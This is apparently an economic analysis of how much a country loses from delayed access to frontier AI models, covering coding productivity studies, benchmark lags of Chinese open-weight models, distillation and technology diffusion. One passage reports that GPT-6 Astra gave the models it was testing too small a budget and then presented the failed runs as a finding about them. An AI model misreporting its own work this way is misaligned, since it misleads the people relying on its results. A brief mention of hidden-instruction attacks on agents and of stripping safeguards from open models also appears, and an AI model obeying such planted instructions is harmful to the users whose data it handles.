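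The study counted "commits", the small packages of changes that developers save as they go. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding supervised agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding independent agents brought it to 180%. Measures closer to the finished software that users get rose less. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases, the numbered versions that developers publish, rose by about 30%.

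Demirer and colleagues explain this with weak links, steps in production that AI does not speed up and that therefore limit total output. Someone still has to review the code, combine it with other people's work and decide whether it is ready. How much these steps hold back the final product depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 1 or more, enough extra code could make up for any shortage of review. At zero, code and review are needed in fixed proportions, so extra code is useless without extra review. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

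In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and people put in the same effort as before at the next stage, output there rises by the factor

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

In the formula, 0.75 is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and the exponents follow from the elasticity of 0.25. As A grows without limit, the expression approaches 1.59, so unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%. The gain shrinks again at each later stage. The table compares the gains measured 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted a tool with the gains the formula gives if the tool only writes code.

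| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Supervised agents, measured | Supervised agents, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | – | 741% | – |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% | 58% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 32% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |

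The formula fits the autocomplete numbers well, which is expected because the researchers estimated its two parameters from them. Under the formula, a tool that only writes code can raise releases by at most 9.5%, however much it writes. Suppose developers in one country have a model that multiplies their code output by eight, and developers in another have one that multiplies it by four. Releases rise by almost the same amount, 9.4% in the first country and 9.3% in the second.

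Supervised agents did better, raising releases by 20%. Extra code alone could not have done that, so the agents must also have helped with later stages, for example by running tests or summarising changes for the reviewer. The researchers' full model accounts for how much human review each unit of AI output needs, and a better AI model could reduce that amount by making fewer mistakes. If the output needs no review at some stage, that stage is no longer a weak link.

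The three generations of tools differ mainly in what the software around the model allows it to do, not in model quality, so an older model in a good agent might beat a newer one that only completes lines. The closest thing to a test of the model itself comes from developers who took up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in its first three weeks. Their gain in commits fell and then settled while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's strongest models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The gain from autocomplete stayed flat in 2022, when its underlying model was not updated. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models were the main reason for the rise. That is plausible, but no comparison group kept the older model, the data end only a few weeks after the new one arrived, and the rise is in commits, not releases.

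Comparisons between products also leave the effect of a better model unclear. Claude Code raised commits by 199%, OpenAI's Codex by 94% and GitHub's own supervised agent by 43%, but more skilled developers may have chosen Claude Code. The percentage gain from supervised agents was also more than three times as large for the least active quarter of developers as for the most active quarter.

Extra software does not always get used. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store was 30,000 to 50,000 a month until early 2025 and rose to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not increase, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Either the additional apps are poor or people have no time to discover them, and a better coding model would help only with the first problem.

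### A trial that lost its participants

Random assignment would avoid much of the doubt that arises when people choose their own tools, but it has become hard to do with programmers. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, has run two such trials. Experienced open-source developers listed their planned tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The second trial began in August 2025 and covered over 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, but neither gain was clearly different from zero.

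METR calls the newer data an unreliable signal. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they left out tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimate.

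Taken at face value, the returning developers went from taking 19% longer with AI to taking 18% less time within a year, a fall of about 30% in relative time. That is far more than Merali's 8%. Better models, better agents or more practice may explain the change, and METR didn't assign developers to older or newer models, which would have helped separate these effects. Better models could plausibly matter this much because the developers had a median of ten years' experience, and a tool that makes too many mistakes takes up more of their time than it saves. A modest improvement can be enough for the tool to start saving them time, so the difference between two models may be largest around that point.

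### When the model does the whole job

In Merali's experiment, workers assisted by AI scored the same whichever model they used, because their editing removed the differences between models. Those differences remain when a customer hands a job over to AI entirely. Models working alone scored half a point higher on quality for each tenfold increase in training computing power, which was growing roughly sixfold a year. At that rate, a model one year older would have scored about 0.4 points lower when working alone.

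The most direct measure of work handed over to AI is the Remote Labor Index. It consists of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, which together took professionals over 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The score is the share of projects on which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as what the client's paid professional delivered.

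The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, developed the index with the data company Scale AI. When the index came out in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects in it. Within eight months, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, against 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were at about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In both comparisons, the best model completed about twice as many projects as the next best.

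A country that still had only Fable 5 in November, five months after that model's release, could hand over to AI fewer than two in five of the projects that Fable 5.2 could complete. The next-best models are also American, so a country without access to any American model would have to use the best open or Chinese one. Its loss would depend on how far that model is behind Fable 5.2.

The benefit to a customer also depends on the price of each attempt. The average project in the index cost about $580. Suppose a customer always tries AI first, pays $100 for the attempt, and hires a professional if it fails. Leaving aside the cost of checking, a model that succeeds 41% of the time saves about $140 per project, and one that succeeds 21% of the time saves about $22. The better model succeeds about twice as often but saves more than six times as much, because the customer also pays for failed attempts.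 So when customers delegate work to AI, the gap in value between models can be larger than the gap in their success rates.

But the best model usually costs more to run. In its June tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed each model $50 per project, except Fable 5, which got $150 because of its higher prices. If the two customers in the example paid those amounts, they would save about $91 with the better model and $72 with the other, a small difference. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Fable 5.2 at its highest setting costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task on a set of benchmark tasks, making it the most expensive of the 73 models with a listed cost.

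The strongest models are worth paying for only for certain work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, judged that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but is better on difficult, complex or long tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, who sell research on the AI industry, likewise think that many tasks don't justify its price. For *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), they therefore built their own benchmark around fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law and quantitative trading, and left out government and real estate. If they are right, a country that lives mainly from tourism or farming has less to lose from restricted access to these models than one that designs chips.

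Even the strongest models still fail at many ordinary jobs. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing charts and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria that a human employee would have to meet. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget, so that 22% of runs produced no answer, and then presented this as a discovery about those models. A month later, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of the standard for employees, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

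Hong and colleagues think this explains why AI's economic effect lags behind its test scores. A 65% result still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes, and a firm hands over a task only once the quality is good enough. Epoch removed the task of making simple charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If most tasks have a threshold like this, the best model is worth a great deal on tasks that only it can do, but it loses that advantage once a second model can do them too. A country with a capability lag would then automate each task later than the leader, with the constant delay that Nelson and Phelps describe.

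### What a one-year lag costs a country

Merali's experiment allows a rough conversion from hours to GDP. It uses a method from the economist Daron Acemoglu, based on a result known as Hulten's theorem. An improvement in one part of the economy raises total output by the size of the improvement multiplied by that part's share of the economy. For AI, the calculation is

GDP gain = share of exposed tasks × labour's share of their cost × productivity gain on those tasks

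Exposed tasks are those that current AI can do or speed up substantially. Merali takes the exposed share (19.9%) and the labour share (57%) from Acemoglu, and uses the measured 81.3% as the initial productivity gain on exposed tasks. These tasks take 8% less time with each further year of model progress, so the gain after n years is 1.813/0.92ⁿ − 1. Merali uses the year-five gain, 175%, as the average for the decade and multiplies it by the two shares to get a GDP gain of about 20%.

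Suppose two countries are alike except that the second gets every model a year later. At the start, the formula gives the first country a GDP gain from AI of 9.2% and the second a gain of 7.6%. The second country therefore gets more than four fifths of the first country's gain, and the first country's GDP is 1.5% higher. After ten years of the same trend, the gains are 36% and 32%, and the first country's GDP is 2.9% higher. With a nine-month lag, its GDP would be 1.2% higher at the start and 2.2% higher after ten years.

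As with any constant delay, the gap widens only while growth is speeding up. The leader's advantage on an exposed task stays at 8.7%, the effect of one year's progress, however long the trend continues, and its advantage in GDP cannot exceed that. On Merali's assumptions, a one-year lag eventually leaves a gap in the level of GDP but not in its growth rate.

The results depend heavily on what goes into the formula:

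| Assumption | Leader's GDP advantage at the start | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Merali's values | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| AI premium of 10% instead of 81.3% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Only a third of exposed work uses AI | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Twice as many exposed tasks (39.8%) | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Models improve twice as fast (16% less time per year) | 3.1% | 10% |
| Exposed tasks are complements to other work (elasticity 0.5) | 0.6% | 0.3% |

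The premium matters less than one might expect, so the doubts about the 81% are less worrying. The yearly rate of improvement matters most over a decade, and it is also the least certain. It could be well below 8%, since Merali's trend partly reflects the difference between AI and no AI. It could also be well above 8%, because models could not take over whole jobs in the experiment. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Success rates do not convert directly into time saved, but so large a rise would be hard to reconcile with an improvement of only 8% a year on work that firms can hand over to AI.

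The last row changes the formula itself. Hulten's theorem works well for small improvements, but Merali applies it to a threefold gain in productivity and keeps the exposed tasks' share of the economy constant. With weak links, the exposed tasks account for less of total cost as they get cheaper, and the remaining work limits output. Demirer and colleagues cite a result by the economist Charles Jones for this case. If AI fully automates tasks that make up a share s of spending, output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s). With Merali's shares, s is 11.3% and AI can never add more than 12.8% of GDP, about a third of what the original formula gives after only ten years.

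If other work holds AI back, the productivity gap caused by a lag shrinks over time. The leader soon has most of the available gain, so a newer model adds little. The laggard gets the same gain a year later, and the gap nearly closes. Jones's result rests on an assumed elasticity of 0.5, and the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated applies to software production, not a whole economy. Even so, the gap caused by the same one-year lag can grow or shrink each year, depending on whether other work holds AI back.

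That calculation counts only the tasks AI could do in 2023, but better models can do more. If every new generation opens up more of the economy, the maximum gain keeps rising, and the leader always has gains that the laggard must wait for. The formula also assumes that models improve at the same speed regardless of who uses them. Merali notes that AI already speeds up research and that the true gains could therefore be much larger.

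## How far behind are the models that a restricted country can still use?

The last calculation gave the second country every model a year late, but the real delay depends on what a restricted country can use instead. If it lost its American models today, it would mostly turn to Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that can compete with them on price and performance. The capability lag is the number of months between the release of a frontier model and the release of an available model that matches it. For a restricted country, this lag therefore mostly depends on how closely a few Chinese companies follow the American leaders. The main ones are Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

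### How long the lag is

Epoch AI tracks the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score, adjusted for the benchmarks' difficulty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been three months behind the best models of any kind, on average, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, its estimate was four months, or 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Chinese models have trailed American ones by more. Epoch AI put their average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The longest lag was the time Chinese developers took to surpass GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

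The US government does its own testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the Commerce Department. Its method comes from school exams. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

so an advantage of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. It scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which had come out a day earlier, scored 1,260. A difference of 460 points gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds on any given task. Where GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time, the DeepSeek model succeeds about 7% of the time. Where GPT-5.5 succeeds 95% of the time, the DeepSeek model manages 57%, and on high-school mathematics competitions both score 95% or more. A country with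 the weaker model therefore loses most on work at the limit of what frontier models can do, and almost nothing on work that older models already do well.

How far a model lags behind the frontier depends on the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using short tasks and long simulated attacks on company networks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers hacking, software, science and mathematics. The table shows two open-weight models and the older closed models they matched.

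| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matches | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | DeepSeek's own selection | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
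| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 |

DeepSeek estimated that it was further behind than its own test scores suggested. Its technical paper put V4 three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up with the leading American models on benchmarks Moonshot published, but within a week British and American government testers found it well behind on cyber tasks. Of the 35 published benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The day after the announcement, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In the government tests, K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 flaws in the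 Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, against an average of 76% for the leading American models (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the American models step 28.5 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results.

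Estimates from the autumn are in the same range as the earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the cybersecurity performance of the best closed models from six to seven months before. On a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, open models trailed by about seven months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record, which is consistent with a lag of several months. On Epoch AI's index, the 8-point gap that corresponded to four months was only about 5% of the leading model's score. Such percentages mean little because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

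### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference between estimates of the lag comes from the choice of tests. If the questions are public, a developer may train on them by accident or adjust a model to raise its scores, which then overstate what it can do on unfamiliar work. Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The lag had been shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and had grown since on both kinds of test.

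Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI's private PortBench test has models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5, and CAISI rated GLM-5.2 significantly below even the older Opus 4.6.

Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on outside companies' servers, where a faulty set-up can make a model perform slightly worse. CAISI avoided this problem by downloading the models and running them itself, and it checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. Closed models may also have had an advantage on FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, because OpenAI had access to problems from it.

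Estimates also differ in how they define a match. Epoch AI's scores have a margin of error, and for its four-month figure it counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag rises to six months.

The British figures measure how far each open model trails closed ones on its release date, when the lag is shortest. Suppose a new open model comes out every three months and matches closed models that are six months old. The lag is then six months on release day and almost nine just before the next release, and averages seven and a half. Epoch AI's index measures the lag every day, so it includes the increase between releases.

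Epoch AI's index covers only models with enough public results, so it can miss strong models that developers keep to themselves and understate the lag. CAISI tested a model not on general sale, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scored 80% on PortBench against GLM-5.2's 42%. This matters little for ordinary firms, because most American firms could not use Mythos Preview either.

Nearly all recent estimates of the lag are between four and ten months, and they show no clear trend. Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months to four, but the British estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the lag may be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models faster. A lag that stays in this range produces a gap in the level of GDP, perhaps 1% or 2% for a nine-month delay on Merali's assumptions.

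### Learning from the leader's answers

The lag stays short partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The developer sends the teacher many questions and tasks and saves the answers, including any working, code and commands to other software. It throws out answers that fail a check, such as code that does not run, and trains the student to produce the remaining answers itself.

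A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. If the teacher's probability for token i is pᵢ and the student's is qᵢ, training adjusts the student to reduce

loss = −Σ pᵢ × ln(qᵢ)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 4%. A student that gives them 50%, 40% and 10% has a loss of 0.77. If the student adopts the teacher's probabilities, the loss falls to 0.39, its lowest possible value. The student has then learned the right answer and also how plausible the teacher considers the wrong ones. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google, who popularised the method in 2015, also flattened the teacher's probabilities during training so that unlikely tokens counted for more.

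Companies that sell access to a model usually return its text but not its full probabilities, so the loss is −ln(q) for the token the teacher wrote. Over many answers, the teacher writes Canberra 90% of the time, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 4%, so the average loss equals the one in the formula. The student can therefore learn the same thing from text alone, but it needs more text.

Copying costs less than discovering because the follower skips most of the search. Developers teach models hard tasks by letting them try repeatedly and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. A developer whose model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand tries pays for a thousand attempts to get one useful example, but would need to buy only two answers from a stronger model that solves it half the time. The follower also avoids many of the failed experiments the leader ran to find out what works.

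Followers use much less computing power to train their models. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index against GPT-5's 150. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about eleven times as many calculations to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Training methods improved everywhere in those months, which explains part of the difference. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much distillation contributed, if at all.

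Distillation alone does not make a student model better than the teacher it imitates, because the loss is lowest when the two are identical. To get ahead, the developer has to train the student further on tasks whose results it can check directly. A student much smaller than its teacher may not be able to match it. Distillation also does not give the follower the leader's chips, customers or the software around the model. A developer that relies on distillation always finishes later than the leader, because it can start only when it can use the teacher.

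Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks and badly on hacking. The Decoder's explanation is that Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few examples of them in its training data. This is plausible for K3, but GLM-5.2 has the opposite pattern. CAISI found it six months behind overall and only four months behind in hacking. If copied answers were the main source of Chinese progress, the lag should be longest in hacking, where American models refuse to answer.

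### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from these models, and federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had evaded access rules to collect their outputs. In the summer of 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

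Fable 5 is unlikely to explain most of K3's ability. Because of the June order, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about eighteen days when Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. That is almost certainly too short to collect the data and train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch. It could have been enough for a final round of training on a nearly finished model, and Moonshot could have learned from older Claude models before that.

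Skill is another explanation for Z.ai's results. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) calls it the simplest one, since the company has worked on this line of models for longer than almost anyone else in the industry. Its first GLM model dates from March 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

The case of Mythos Preview is also evidence that Chinese developers can advance without copying the newest model. The House committee reports that an American developer tested Z.ai's newest open-weight model in September and found that it could build complete attacks on software flaws at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Z.ai presumably saw very few of Mythos Preview's answers, so it must have reached that level mostly by other means, though it may have learned from weaker American models that were on sale.

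Distillation probably shortens the lag, but nobody has measured by how much. The effect depends on the follower's access to the leader's outputs, and so on how Washington or the developers design a restriction. Under an American order against Canada alone, Canada could still use Chinese models, and Chinese developers could still distill American ones. Chinese developers would lose access if an order took a model away from everyone, as in June, or if a rule reserved the best models for a few vetted partners. Every country that relies on Chinese models would then get improvements later.

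If developers put each frontier model on general sale six months later than they do now, the part of the lag that comes from distillation would grow by about six months and then stop growing. Chinese developers could also learn from older American models, from one another's open-weight models and from published research. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects that chip controls and the current crackdown on distillation could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. A nine-month lag is within the range of today's estimates and shorter than the 14 months of the GPT-4 period.

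### Falling prices

A restricted country also benefits because any capability quickly gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy fell faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within eighteen months.

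If costs fall 13-fold a year, they halve every three and a quarter months. By Latham-Proença's arithmetic, a country that pays twice as much as the leader, relative to wages, would automate each task a little over three months later than the leader, and one that pays ten times as much would do so about eleven months later. This applies to tasks that an available model can already do but that are still too expensive to automate. Lower prices do not help with tasks that only the newest model can do.

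Chinese open-weight models are much cheaper than American flagships of similar ability. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. For Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. But American companies also sell cheap models. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which is about equally capable, and found the Chinese model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. It ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. So most of the saving comes from accepting an older level of ability, and only a modest part comes from choosing a Chinese model.

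In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card reach the abilities of frontier models within a year. Restrictions on last year's abilities are hard to enforce once models that have them can run on a desktop computer.

### Enough chips to run them

To use a downloaded model widely, a country also needs enough chips to run it. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each, the format Z.ai seems to use for GLM-5.2. Holding them in memory takes about twenty Nvidia H200 chips. Thousands of users can share one such installation, but a country that wants AI in most of its offices needs very many of them, or has to rent them abroad.

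Chips are scarce everywhere. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an estimate that the number of tokens the world can generate is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Use cannot grow faster than supply for long, so sellers will have to raise prices or ration their customers. A country with little computing power of its own could then have a model only six months behind the frontier but too few chips for most of its firms to use it. Benchmarks would show a short lag, but the model would have little effect on productivity.

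Chips limit training too. American controls on the most advanced chips have pushed Chinese companies towards open models built on "good enough" technology, according to DW. This strategy works as long as a follower can match last year's frontier with a fraction of the computing power. It would work less well if the leaders' next advances came mainly from much larger training runs, as the Carnegie researchers assume in their Chokepoint World. The chip controls would then put every country that depends on Chinese models further behind, including countries that can buy as many chips as they like.

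### Who controls the substitutes

Firms can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, and can adapt it to their work. But such models have drawbacks that benchmark scores leave out. An AI agent that reads email or documents may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden there. GLM-5.2 resisted such attacks better than other open-weight models, but it failed sooner than the closed American models when CAISI kept searching for new attacks. An earlier CAISI test found security shortcomings and censorship in DeepSeek's models. A bank that does not trust a model with its customers' messages will not use it for that work, so the bank is further behind than benchmark scores suggest.

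Criminals benefit from open models too. According to the House committee, anyone can remove the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committee also cites public reports that the attacker who broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. It wants the United States to track where Chinese models run and to set rules with allies. The United States might then object to a country using Chinese models even after cutting it off from American ones.

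The supply of new open models depends on Chinese companies and the Chinese government. Alibaba already offers some of its models, including Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as an online service. Other countries have lost little so far, because Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, from the same spring, scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index (152 against 149). Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee says that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. In its view, China gives models away to make other countries dependent on them, and is beginning to charge. If that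 is right, a restricted country should expect higher prices sooner than an end to supply, because a supplier earns nothing from customers it has cut off.

On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use these models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The controls would not apply to technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so existing open models would not be affected. New open-source exports would get simplified licences, which would make them only slightly harder to publish. But Beijing could refuse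 a licence, which would give it some of the power over Chinese models that Washington used over American ones in June.

If Chinese companies stopped publishing models and nobody replaced them, the best open-weight model would stay the same while the frontier moved on. The lag would then grow by a month every month until the restricted country found another source of new models. More expensive chips, later releases or less distillation would each lengthen the lag only by a fixed amount. The country could still pay for Chinese models online, if Beijing allowed it, or pool money with others to train its own. Its own models would start several months behind the frontier, but the lag would stop growing if they improved as fast as the leaders' models.

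## Is access the main obstacle, or slow adoption?

A country that lost access to American models today could replace them with ones that match the frontier of four to ten months ago. Countries have usually taken years or decades to make good use of a new technology, even when anyone could buy it. If AI spreads the same way, slow adoption will hold back a restricted country far more than the lag in capability. But AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did, so data on how countries use it now matter as much as the historical record.

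### How earlier technologies spread

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) traced 15 technologies through 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag was shorter for newer technologies. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

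A country has telephones once the first exchange opens, but it may still have very few of them fifty years later. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, therefore measured the date of arrival and the intensity of use separately, for 25 technologies and 139 countries. They plotted how much of each technology a country used, relative to the size of its economy, against time. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, but in some countries they start later and in others they level off lower. Without the terms for income and general conditions in the country, their equation is roughly

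log of use = level + trend × time + b × ln(years since invention − adoption lag)

The trend and b are the same for every country, so countries differ only in their level and their adoption lag. The lag affects how sharply the curve bends. Five years after a technology arrives, another five years double the number inside the logarithm, and use rises steeply. Fifty years after it arrives, another five years increase that number by only a tenth. A country whose curve is still bending sharply must have started recently, so the economists can estimate when the technology arrived even if the earliest records are missing. The level gives the intensity of use. To compare technologies measured in different units, such as tonnes of steel and numbers of computers, they express intensity by its effect on productivity, relative to 17 rich countries they call "Western", including Japan.

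| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Average intensity of use (Western = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 69 years | 72% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

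These averages include the Western countries. Across all 25 technologies, the average lag was 42 years. Lags fell everywhere, and fell fastest in poor countries. Based on the researchers' trend lines, a technology invented in 1820 took 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach any other. For one invented in 1983, the lags are 11 and 14 years.

Intensity of use, by contrast, diverged. Non-Western countries' use of a technology, relative to Western countries' use, was about 0.5% lower for each year later it was invented. But the gap was widest for cars, tractors and harvesters, and narrower for computers and phones, so the trend line probably overstates the gap for the newest technologies.

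In 1820, average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model, differences in technology adoption reproduced about three quarters of this widening. The late arrival of technologies explains much of the widening in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use explains it in the twentieth. The main weakness is that intensity is a residual, so it includes everything that holds back a particular technology in a particular country, from bad roads to tariffs. Comin and Mestieri don't try to say which of these matters. They also discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise.

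Export orders and staged releases delay a technology's arrival, but poor countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich ones do. The divergence of the twentieth century took place between countries that already had the technology, so countries have fallen behind for a century before, mostly without a ban. In an earlier version of their study, however, Comin and Hobijn (2006) found that where adoption lags were important, they came largely from low schooling and a lack of openness to trade.

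### Why factories were slow to profit from electricity

Commercial power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories, and their share reached half only around 1920. Productivity in American manufacturing then grew unusually fast during the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in 1990, when people were asking why computers had done so little for productivity.

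A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion from the shaft to the machines. Machines had to stand along the shaft, and factories had several floors to keep the shafts short. The first owners to buy electric motors often replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but little else.

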